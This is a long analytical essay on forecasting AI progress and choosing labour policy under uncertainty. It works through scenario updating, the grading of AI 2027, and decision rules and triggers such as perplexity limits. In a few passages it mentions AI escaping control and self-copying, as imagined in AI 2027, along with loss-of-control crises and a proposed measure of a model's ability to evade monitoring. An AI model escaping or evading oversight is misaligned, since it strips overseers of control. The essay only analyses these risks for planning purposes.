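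The scenarios are scored too. If the outcome is yes, the accelerated scenario receives a logarithmic penalty of 0.36 and the slow one a penalty of 3.00. The difference of 2.64 is the natural logarithm of 14, and the odds between the two scenarios shift by a factor of 14, from 25:20 to 50:2.9. Reweighting the scenarios is therefore the same as keeping a running total of each one's logarithmic score.

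The answer also changes the forecast for clerical jobs. If the chance of a one-quarter fall within each scenario stays the same, the overall chance rises from 40% to 59% after a yes and drops to 30% after a no. The forecaster must write down the likelihoods before the answer arrives, because afterwards it would be tempting to decide that the result was always likely under one's favourite scenario.

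### Moving too far

The table can be used to check for overreaction. The accelerated scenario's weight has a 35% chance of rising to 50% and a 65% chance of falling to about 11.5%, so its expected weight is 25%, the same as its current weight. This must hold for any consistent set of weights. If a forecaster plans to raise the weight after a yes but leave it unchanged after a no, the ministry can spot the mistake before either outcome occurs.

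It can also look at how much forecasts swing. When someone starts at 40% and updates correctly until the answer is known, the squared changes add up to 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, on average. Going from 40% to 70% and back twice already gives 0.36. There could be good reasons for that on one question, but the same pattern across 30 questions would mean the forecaster was overreacting to news.

Cotra may have overreacted to one new model's results on METR's software tasks in March 2026. The model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, and she concluded that it was "no longer very plausible" that agents would still struggle half the time with 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress. By November METR had measured the best public models' time horizon at 27 hours, which means they still failed nearly half of 24-hour tasks. But METR had switched to harder tasks by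 then, so this doesn't prove that she overreacted.

Counting the same evidence twice is a more common way to move too far. Suppose the audited payroll trial succeeds, and a month later a second company's system passes the same test. If the forecaster applies the same likelihoods again, the probability of the accelerated scenario rises from 50% to 71%. But once one system has passed, a second success is likely in any scenario, so the forecaster should use the likelihood of a second success given the first. If those likelihoods are 60%, 80%, 90% and 80% across the four scenarios, the probability of the accelerated scenario rises only to 53%.

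The four AI outcomes in the tournament show how large the error can be. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for them gives about one in 32,000, which would be a catastrophic failure if the outcomes were independent. But better language models drove all four, so the superforecasters faced something closer to one big surprise than four separate ones.

In August 2026, three methods of estimating when AI would automate coding gave almost the same answer. One used how much AI speeds up programmers, another used AI companies' revenue, and the third used time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, took the agreement as a somewhat encouraging sign. It deserves little weight because each of them chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results first, but acknowledged that they might have leaned towards their existing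 views without noticing.

### When the residual grows

Some evidence fits none of the written scenarios. Suppose the leading AI companies stop selling their best systems and use them only in-house. The forecaster had given this a 2% chance under each written scenario and a 10% chance under the residual, so the residual's weight rises from 10% to 36%. A second event with the same probabilities would raise it to 74%.

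The answer depends heavily on the 10%. At 30%, the first event alone would raise the residual to 62%. But a forecaster can't give 30% to every strange event, because the residual has to cover so many. A forecaster who treats every surprise as exactly what the residual predicted will raise its probability without learning anything.

If the residual keeps growing for good reasons, the scenarios share a false assumption, for example that AI companies want to sell AI to employers. The ministry should then write a new scenario without that assumption and move part of the residual's weight to it, perhaps 50 of the 74 points. The new scenario shouldn't gain extra weight for "predicting" the events that inspired it, only for doing well on later questions. The remaining 24 points stay in the residual, because the forecaster has been surprised twice and could be surprised again.

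Professional forecasters keep a residual too. In August 2026 Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown unknowns. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* records that Lifland also lengthened his forecast for such reasons. Both assumed that the unknowns would mostly cause delay. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised them in the opposite direction, with a speed-up that was very unlikely under their model.

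Lifland and colleagues first had to ask whether the model or the measurement was wrong. They explored several explanations for the model's failure without reaching a strong conclusion. They also kept the model and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. That result relies on a small share of the simulations from a model that had just failed. They were right to compare it with simpler extrapolations, most of which gave later dates. But several of those also used data from Anthropic, so they add less support than the same number of independent extrapolations would.

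### AI 2027 and its authors' dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is the most thoroughly graded AI scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Unlike Kahn or the UK government, they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they included many dates and numbers so that people could check the scenario.

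The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In mid-2025 AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. Coding automation arrives in early 2026, and in mid-2026 China merges its AI projects to catch up. By January 2027 OpenBrain has a system that might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Superhuman coders follow in March. In October an oversight committee must decide whether to slow down, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. The "slowdown" ending is more hopeful.

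Many readers took 2027 to be the date the authors expected. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. A mode and a median can differ a lot. For example, a forecaster might give 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spread the other 50% thinly over later years. The mode is then 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, and the forecaster sees a 75% chance that the event will come after 2027.

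The writing method also tends to produce early dates. The authors wrote one period, then the next, until they reached an ending. In a story with five steps, each step might most likely take four months but average six, because some delays are very long. A writer who always picks the most likely duration would end the story after 20 months, while the real sequence would take 30 on average.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AI that automates coding was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April they moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier because time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5, and because the new coding agents had impressed them (FutureSearch, *AI 2027 Update*, 2026). By August the medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for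 Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who still gave a 10% chance that it would happen after October 2070. In November everyone who wrote the newest update expected a more demanding milestone, a superhuman AI researcher, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

Good updating tends to move forecasts in both directions, though critics might call this flip-flopping. A forecaster who can predict which way the next revision will go should already have made it. The question behind the August forecasts is also clearer than before, because they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically possible. The earlier documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some of the authors had ignored these. Part of the movement between updates could therefore come from a change in the question.

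More data doesn't always make forecasters more certain. AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of evidence should narrow the uncertainty on average, but that signs of slower progress could widen it by spreading the probability over more distant years.

### Grading the story

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the pace of real progress with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A measure that advanced half as far as predicted has a pace of 0.5. Overall, the paper estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. In the scenario, the development of superhuman AI takes place during 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario's publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the paper moves the window to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

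The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category to stop that subject from dominating, and got 58–66%. This choice was reasonable, although it made them look worse than using the individual predictions, which had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The individual results were mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The leading American companies were within two months of one another, whereas the story put them three to nine months apart. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story predicted that agents would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The authors put the best actual score at 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as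 predicted.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside check, gives a more favorable assessment. It credits the same model, Claude Opus 4.1, with 80% in August and a newer model with 82% at the end of September, and judges the prediction three points short and a month late. Two careful people grading the same model on the same test can thus find either a fifth or three-fifths of the expected progress, depending on which published score they use.

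The lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up AI research. A writer for the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that this was the forecast's most important component, and that it stood at only 17% while benchmarks and data centres had raised the overall figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the story's starting point, which changes the measured pace. As a hypothetical example, suppose the story has the speed-up growing from 20% to 40%, and later evidence puts it at 5% at the start and 23% at the end. Measured from the original starting point, the speed-up has grown by three of the predicted 20 points, or 15% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected one, it has grown by 18 points, or 90% of that pace. The critic was still right that the forecast had been wrong about the level.

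In the latest full regrading, in August 2026, the authors put the pace at 70–90%, with 75% as a central figure. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because they had removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks where progress had been slower than predicted. They judged the predictions for early 2026 very accurate and those for mid-2026 less accurate. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects, and American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. Their biggest numerical error was about how much the public cares about AI.

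In November the authors estimated from METR's report that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story. Within nine months, this measure had gone from the worst score to one of the best. But it is only one item, and the score depends on an estimate that Tadepalli and others dispute. At the last full count, most measures were somewhat behind the story. As of December 2026, the one its ending depends on most may be ahead.

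### Hit rates elsewhere

Other forecasters count hits. Since 2018 the annual State of AI Report has closed with about ten predictions for the following year, which its authors grade in the next edition. For the reports from 2018 to 2024 they recorded 31 hits, eight partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 59% counting each partial hit as half. State of AI Report (2026) records two hits, five partial hits and three misses for the 2025 predictions, which lowers the overall rates to 48% and 57%.

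For that last year, the hit rate is 20% if partials count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. One prediction was that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. State of AI Report graded it a partial because the first part came true. A strict grader would call it a miss because the prediction required both.

None of these figures measures calibration, because the predictions carry no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would show good calibration if the authors had thought each prediction about 48% likely, but very poor calibration if they had been 90% sure of each one. The hit rate is also weak evidence of skill unless we have some idea of how hard the predictions were. The authors point out that they could score well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen.

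Their misses are still useful. Several were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. They did better on what companies would do with AI (75% with half credit) than on geopolitics or investment (38% each), though the last two scores are based on only four predictions each.

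Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is harder to grade because its claims are broader. Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected the American government to take over its development. A public scorecard compiled two years later lists eight main predictions, with three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The one marked wrong is that freely available models would fall behind and leave American companies with a lasting lead. Freely available Chinese models were only months behind in mid-2026, but the best systems were still proprietary, so a sympathetic reader could call the prediction correct.

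Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking many people for a number. In a survey for 2025, forecasters expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the result was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. The graders still overlap, since the AI Futures Project helped write the analysis, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*.

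### How much a good grade is worth

*AI 2027* received harsher grades from its own writers than from the outsider, though forecasters with a stake in a story may grade it generously. The larger difficulty is deciding what a match between a story and the news means.

In April 2026 FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed dates to *AI 2027* and thought the story too fast, found the parallels between the story and real events unnerving. In the story, officials sideline people who sympathise with AI safety in May 2027. In February 2026 the US Defense Secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused certain terms, though a judge later blocked the designation. The story's fictional AI company, OpenBrain, keeps a dangerous model to itself in January 2027. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model that was very good at hacking to about 40 organisations.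 FutureSearch moved its date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

These events came early and out of order, before the superhuman coders, and with different people in the main roles. That supports the authors' sense of which conflicts AI would cause but weakens the causal chain that links them. A planner who relied on the chain would have expected governments and AI companies to come into conflict a year later than they did. FutureSearch admits that it couldn't measure how many details were right, and a long story contains so many details that some will resemble the news by chance. One remedy is to mix the story's predictions with invented ones and give the list to graders who have read neither the story nor its reviews.

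Early hits are also weak evidence about the ending. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* combines two stories, and that success with the first doesn't imply success with the second. In the first, things go along fairly normally until early 2027. In the second, AI leaps to doing most office work. Its writers called one of their correct predictions easy because it was already true when they published. Suppose believers in rapid takeoff gave each of ten such items a 90% chance and sceptics gave each 85%. If all ten came true, the odds would shift towards the believers' view by a factor of only 1.8, even if the items were independent. A single item to which believers gave 70% and sceptics 30% would shift the odds by a factor of 2.3 if it came true.

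Lifland expects plenty of evidence that separates the two views before AGI arrives, but worries that people won't update on it because it will need careful interpretation. The ministry can make the evidence easier to interpret by asking both camps now for probabilities on the same short list of questions, and by paying someone with no stake in the answers to grade the forecasts.

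## Choosing actions across different futures

The labour ministry now has scenarios and rough probabilities, but it still has to decide what to do this year. It could wait until payroll clerks start losing their jobs. It could prepare in stages, as in its original plan, with a small retraining scheme, a draft benefit law and a trigger for doing more. Or it could prepare fully, by opening training centres for every payroll clerk and passing the law at once.

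The table gives invented losses for each option. A loss combines the money the ministry spends with the harm to clerks, so lower numbers are better.

| Option | Slow progress | Continued progress | Accelerated progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Staged preparation | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| Full preparation | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Each option is best in one scenario, so the ministry needs a rule for choosing between them.

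### Expected loss, regret and acceptable loss

The expected loss of an option is its average loss across the scenarios, weighted by probability. The ministry sets aside the forecaster's 10% residual because it cannot estimate losses for that portion. The remaining weights, rescaled to add up to 100%, are 22% for slow progress, 50% for continued progress and 28% for accelerated progress. If an auditor confirms by the end of 2027 that an AI system has run a firm's payroll for a month, the forecaster's reweighting changes these weights to 3%, 42% and 55%.

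| Option | Expected loss now | Expected loss after the audit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 37.8 | 63.1 | 90 |
| Staged preparation | 12.9 | 18.8 | 18 |
| Full preparation | 14.7 | 12.4 | 20 |

Staged preparation has the lowest expected loss now, and full preparation would have the lowest after a successful audit. If slow and continued progress keep their present proportions, full preparation becomes the better choice when accelerated progress reaches 34% of the rescaled weight. A forecaster who gave accelerated progress 25% before rescaling and one who gave it 30% would both choose staged preparation, so the ministry does not need to settle their disagreement. The residual could change the choice only if full preparation did at least 16.5 points better than staged preparation in those unknown futures, which is nearly as large as its advantage under accelerated progress.

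The last column of the table is calculated without probabilities. Under the statistician L. J. Savage's minimax regret rule, the ministry finds each option's largest regret and picks the option with the smallest one. Staged preparation wins by only two points, too narrow a margin to rely on when the losses are rough estimates.

A wildcard can change that margin. Suppose governments halt the use of AI. The losses are then 5 for waiting, 15 for staged preparation and 40 for full preparation, because the new training centres go unused and employers want to rehire their clerks. The regrets are as follows.

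| Option | Slow | Continued | Accelerated | Government halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 12 | 90 | 0 |
| Staged preparation | 5 | 0 | 18 | 10 |
| Full preparation | 20 | 7 | 0 | 35 |

The largest regret of full preparation rises from 20 to 35, while that of staged preparation stays at 18. This makes the case for staged preparation look much stronger, even though nobody has said how likely a halt is. Under expected loss, staged preparation would be the better choice again after a successful audit only if the probability of a halt were above 20%.

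Minimax regret treats a one-in-a-million halt the same as a likely one. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, list this sensitivity to improbable disasters among the rule's known faults. They add that people can manipulate a group's choice by misreporting how much weight they give each future.

The rule's recommendation can also change when someone proposes an option that nobody would choose. Suppose an official suggests guaranteeing every payroll clerk a public job for life, with losses of 60, 40 and 5 in the original three scenarios. Its regret under slow progress is 60, so the ministry would never choose it. But its loss of 5 is now the lowest under accelerated progress, which raises the largest regret of staged preparation to 23. The rule therefore favors full preparation, whose largest regret is still 20. Adding the job guarantee does not change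 the expected losses of the other options.

With satisficing, the ministry sets a limit on the loss it can accept and counts the scenarios in which each option stays within it, without comparing that option with the best one. With a limit of 10, staged preparation passes in two of the three original scenarios and full preparation in one. With a limit of 20, full preparation passes in all three and staged preparation in two. With a limit of 30, both pass in all three. Because the choice of limit can change which option does better, the ministry has to justify its limit before it sees the results.

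### Robust Decision Making

Three scenarios are few enough to check by hand. Robust Decision Making, a method from RAND, uses computers to test options against hundreds to millions of scenarios. Lempert and colleagues look for a strategy that is robust according to the values of everyone involved. They usually measure robustness by regret, the gap between a strategy's result and the best achievable one. Sometimes they divide this gap by the best result, because missing out on $100 matters more when the best strategy earns $200 than when it earns $1 million.

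To use the method, the ministry would need a model that links AI capability, the speed of adoption and the rate at which displaced clerks find work. Analysts would test every option against thousands of combinations of these factors. They would then identify the combinations in which staged preparation has the highest regret and work out what those have in common. If staged preparation failed mainly when vacancies collapsed within a year, they could add a faster way to expand retraining and run the test again.

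In an early application, described by Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) in *Tough enough?*, Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-saving technology, and a combination of the two. They used a search algorithm to select 1,611 plausible sets of assumptions from a range too large to examine in full. The combination could beat a tax alone if people's preferences varied and either the technology offered increasing returns to scale or people learned about it by adopting it. They introduced probabilities only after this step, to map how likely severe climate damage and these market conditions had to be for the combination to be the better choice. The ministry's 34% threshold serves the same purpose.

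Lempert and colleagues advise including some futures that may prove impossible, because leaving out an important future does more harm than including an impossible one. Most builders of scenario sets instead filter such futures out, but computers make it practical to keep them. In their example, on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century, Lempert and colleagues found no fixed strategy that was robust. They turned to strategies that set near-term milestones and adjust later, then searched for the future in which their preferred strategy did worst.

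The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that the method avoids probabilities as fully as its users hope. Counting the futures in which an option does acceptably well requires giving each future a weight, and these weights behave much like probabilities. In the ministry's table, with a loss limit of 10, staged preparation passes in two out of three scenarios and full preparation in one. If the planners split accelerated progress into a version with an arms race and a version without one, and the losses are the same in both, each option passes in two out of four scenarios. The options are then tied, even though the planners have learned nothing new about AI.

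They also note that Lempert and colleagues do not specify how small a "small regret" has to be. No one can yet show that the method improves long-term results, because it is recent and its users apply it to decisions whose effects take decades to appear. That is a fair complaint, although every rival method for long-term policy has much the same problem.

Mogensen and Thorstad partially defend satisficing by comparing it to an election in which each reasonable set of probabilities is a voter. If 60% of the voters prefer some combination of tax and subsidy, 40% prefer the tax alone, and each voter picks one favourite, two versions of the combination may get 30% each and lose to the tax. If voters can instead approve every option they find acceptable, most supporters of one combination will approve the other too, and the tax no longer wins just because its opponents' vote is split. A ministry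 that compares several similar versions of staged preparation has the same reason to ask which options are acceptable instead of which is best.

These objections are weaker against the search for failures than against the counting. A future in which staged preparation leaves thousands of clerks without support is worth knowing about whatever its probability, and the ministry may be able to fix the weakness cheaply. But it needs probabilities again to decide how much to pay for the fix.

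### Policies for any timeline, and policies that depend on one

Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI without a computer model. They distinguish policies that make sense only on a particular timeline from investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. For governments, these investments include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. The policies that depend on timing include strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if advanced AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to workers, which makes sense if it is further off.

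The investments described as robust come without cost estimates, which makes the label hard to check. A small team that evaluates AI systems might be worth having in every scenario, while a team ten times as large might not. Separating robust investments from those that depend on the scenario is most useful for exposing hidden assumptions. For example, an official who proposes to wait is already relying on a forecast and should have to state it.

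The advice on timing follows the three stages of capability, adoption and economic effect. Governments should base security measures on capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Support for research and training should stay steady, since stopping and starting is expensive. Policies for workers can respond to measured effects, such as job losses and falling wages.

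The labour ministry belongs mostly in the last group, which seems to favour waiting. But Sarma and colleagues warn that governments need years to pass benefit laws, build up retraining capacity and find the money. They also acknowledge that responding gradually works only if disruption unfolds over years. If AI quickly took over a broad range of office work, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to retrain for. The timing rule depends on how fast AI spreads, which is one of the main questions experts disagree on. The safest course for the ministry is to do the slow legal and administrative work now and use labour-market data to decide when to spend the larger sums.

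### Rating what governments can do

Planning for the most likely disaster has failed before. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people could spread without symptoms. The response to COVID-19 was ineffective, and a later official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

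Mengesha and colleagues think British planning for AI has a similar weakness. The country's National Security Risk Assessment requires an estimate of likelihood and leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or fall below a one-in-100,000-year likelihood. They propose asking which government capabilities would be useful across many AI crises. These might include cutting off the deployment of a dangerous model and coordinating action with other countries.

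Their design pairs each of 65 capabilities with each of 28 scenarios covering biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and extreme concentration of power. For each pairing, raters answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the scenario calls for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate effectiveness and harmful side effects on three-point scales. The team then applies five rules to the same ratings.

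| Rule | What a capability needs in order to count in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No-regret | It helps, without severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do-no-harm | It helps, and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps, and nothing can replace it |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

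Each rule gives the share of scenarios in which a capability counts. The team never compares a capability with the best alternative, so "no-regret" here does not mean zero regret in the sense used above.

Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which containing a deployed AI system came first, at 32% of scenarios. Containment was needed less often than coordination, but it could stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions counted in just 4% of scenarios under this rule because coordination, though often useful, was seldom decisive.

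Because most rules gave similar rankings, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start work before it agrees on how much risk to accept. But the rules all use the same ratings, and several differ by only one condition, so some agreement was likely. Ratings from a different group of people would test the rankings better than a sixth rule would.

They also found that governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitutes. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of all 12 working would be 28%. On this evidence, a government that funds half of such a list may get much less than half of the protection. Staged preparation would have the same problem if it left essential parts until last.

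These rankings are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge, because the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and relied on its own members instead of a panel of outside experts. They also concede that leaving the scenarios unweighted is not neutral, because defences against cyberattacks score higher when the library contains more cyberattacks. And since the library leans towards severe scenarios, a high rank does not show that a capability would be worth its cost if progress were slow.

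Two of their recommendations are worth following despite these doubts because they require few resources. A government could name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check that its officials already have working contacts in AI companies and allied governments. Officials built such networks during the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19, when they had little time to do so.

### Does under-preparation cost more?

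Many people argue that governments should prepare for early, dangerous AI because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues write that if transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators might respond chaotically. If it arrives in 2050 instead, a government that started preparing in the 2020s will still have gained skilled staff and better ways to monitor AI. The Strategist adds that long-term precautions often lose out to short-term priorities, so organisations may do too little even when they accept the argument.

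Preparing too much also has drawbacks. Money that a government spends on a speculative danger cannot go to hospitals or to workers who need help now. Rules written too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, and limits on freely available models may leave power with a few laboratories. Restrictions could also hold back AI tools that defend against attacks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued, so these losses attract less attention than a disaster would.

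Sarma and colleagues also record the objection that the asymmetry can justify almost any level of spending. The arithmetic supports this objection, since someone who wanted a bigger budget could justify it by assuming a worse disaster. If the ministry raised its estimated loss from waiting under accelerated progress from 100 to a million, and slow progress were the only alternative, full preparation would beat waiting whenever the chance of accelerated progress exceeded 0.002%.

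The ministry can resist this by evaluating each additional step separately. Compared with waiting, staged preparation is 5 points worse under slow progress and 72 points better under accelerated progress. If those were the only two scenarios, this first step would be worth taking once accelerated progress had a chance above 6.5%. Going on to full preparation is another 15 points worse under slow progress and only 18 points better under accelerated progress, so most of the asymmetry comes from the first step, and the second would be worth taking only if the chance exceeded 45%.

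Sarma and colleagues resolve the argument by favouring actions that help across many futures. For dangerous capabilities, they also advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they consider unneeded evaluation facilities a much smaller loss than an unexpected threat. This reasoning is persuasive for testing laboratories, but less helpful for decisions with no middle option that keeps losses small, such as whether to forbid the release of a useful but risky model. The government then has to compare two large losses, even if it calls one of the choices precautionary.

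### Adaptive plans

The ministry can prepare in stages now and move to full preparation if the payroll audit succeeds. This adaptive plan has an expected loss of 10.6, compared with 12.9 for staying with staged preparation and 14.7 for preparing fully from the start. The calculation assumes that full preparation works equally well if it starts after the audit. The adaptive plan remains worthwhile unless the delay adds more than about six points to the loss from full preparation.

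Lempert and colleagues describe a framework for such plans that combines actions to shape the future, actions to limit the damage if things go badly, and signposts that warn when to change course. The ministry might pay employers to retrain clerks they no longer need, keep its benefit law ready and watch clerical vacancies. Lempert and colleagues also warn that leaders can pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices, hoping the problem will go away or become someone else's responsibility. There is reason to suspect this when a plan to "monitor developments" has no trigger, budget or named official.

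A trigger has to leave enough time to act. The ministry's original trigger requires clerical vacancies to fall for three quarters in a row. If the statistics office needs another three months to publish the last figure, the ministry won't know the trigger has been met until a year after the fall began. If the training centres then take 18 months to open, clerks who lost their jobs at the start will have waited two and a half years. The ministry could react to earlier evidence, such as the audit, or shorten the delay by choosing buildings and hiring teachers in advance.

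Earlier evidence is usually less certain, and combining indicators involves a trade-off between missed accelerations and false alarms. Suppose two independent indicators each detect 80% of real accelerations and each give a false alarm 10% of the time. If the ministry acts when either one goes off, it detects 96% of accelerations but has false alarms 19% of the time. If it waits for both, false alarms drop to 1%, but it misses 36% of accelerations. Acting on either makes sense for an inexpensive review, while the ministry might wait for both before spending the full budget.

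Sarma and colleagues are cautious about "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI systems have passed professional exams, reached the top of difficult benchmarks and gained users very quickly, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to structure regular assessments.

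This history is weak evidence against triggers, because governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed those milestones. A better reason for caution is that thresholds are hard to define. Sarma and colleagues, for example, suggest reconsidering longer timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027. But a system with that time horizon fails half of such tasks, and the study does not specify what success rate would count.

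If everything is left to judgement, officials can always find a reason why a milestone does not matter. The ministry could make the review automatic and require the minister either to expand retraining or to publish reasons for not doing so. Mengesha and colleagues favour deciding in advance who will act and with what authority, but their method does not specify when to act.

A trigger can depend on expectations as well as observations. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company counts as met if it observes or expects such acceleration. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

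Acting on expectations gives a company more time to prepare, which matters if acceleration could outpace its safeguards. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has judged its own expectations honestly. METR's assessment, released five days earlier, was heavily redacted, and Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Here the company decided that a threshold in its own policy applied, so it does not seem to have been avoiding its commitments. But a company under pressure to release a model could use the same discretion to decide that it expected nothing unusual. An expectation-based trigger would be easier to trust if an independent evaluator made the forecast, or at least recorded the company's forecast so that people could score it later.

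### OpenAI, Anthropic and the perplexity yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers across the industry agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not train models past a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One example would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

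Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average logarithmic penalty for those predictions, the same score that forecasters use. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model would then be giving the correct token a probability of about 50% on average (using the geometric mean).

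The proposed measure has two advantages as a trigger. Unlike a limit on computing power, it reflects better algorithms as well as larger computers, and developers can calculate it regardless of how much of the research AI has done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes it as one useful measure but points out that it covers only pretraining. By this measure, OpenAI's models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although they became far more capable.

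Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, and developers can shift the figure by changing how they train or test a model. A limit might also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The summary also gives figures for OpenAI's models, including an index of general capability on which higher is better.

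| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 the same, and it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These figures make a strong case against using perplexity alone. They are weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which allows for other measurements, but he doesn't specify what those would be or how much they would matter.

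Companies also divide text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a 50% chance. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 0.69, while one that splits it in two averages 0.35 per token. Anthropic would therefore seem closer to a shared limit than it was. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on the text and the testing code.

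Kaplan's article favours using several measures together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how much of the research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer than loss to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent, but they are harder to reduce to one number, and several depend on the company's own judgement. A government that wanted to enforce a limit could use loss as an early warning and rely on independent tests of capability and oversight to decide whether training may continue.

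Both approaches are less useful to the labour ministry, because a lower loss would not show whether an AI system can get payslips right or whether employers will buy it. An audited month of real payroll work would be a better trigger, provided that before the result arrives the ministry names the auditor, defines an acceptable error rate and reserves the money for retraining.
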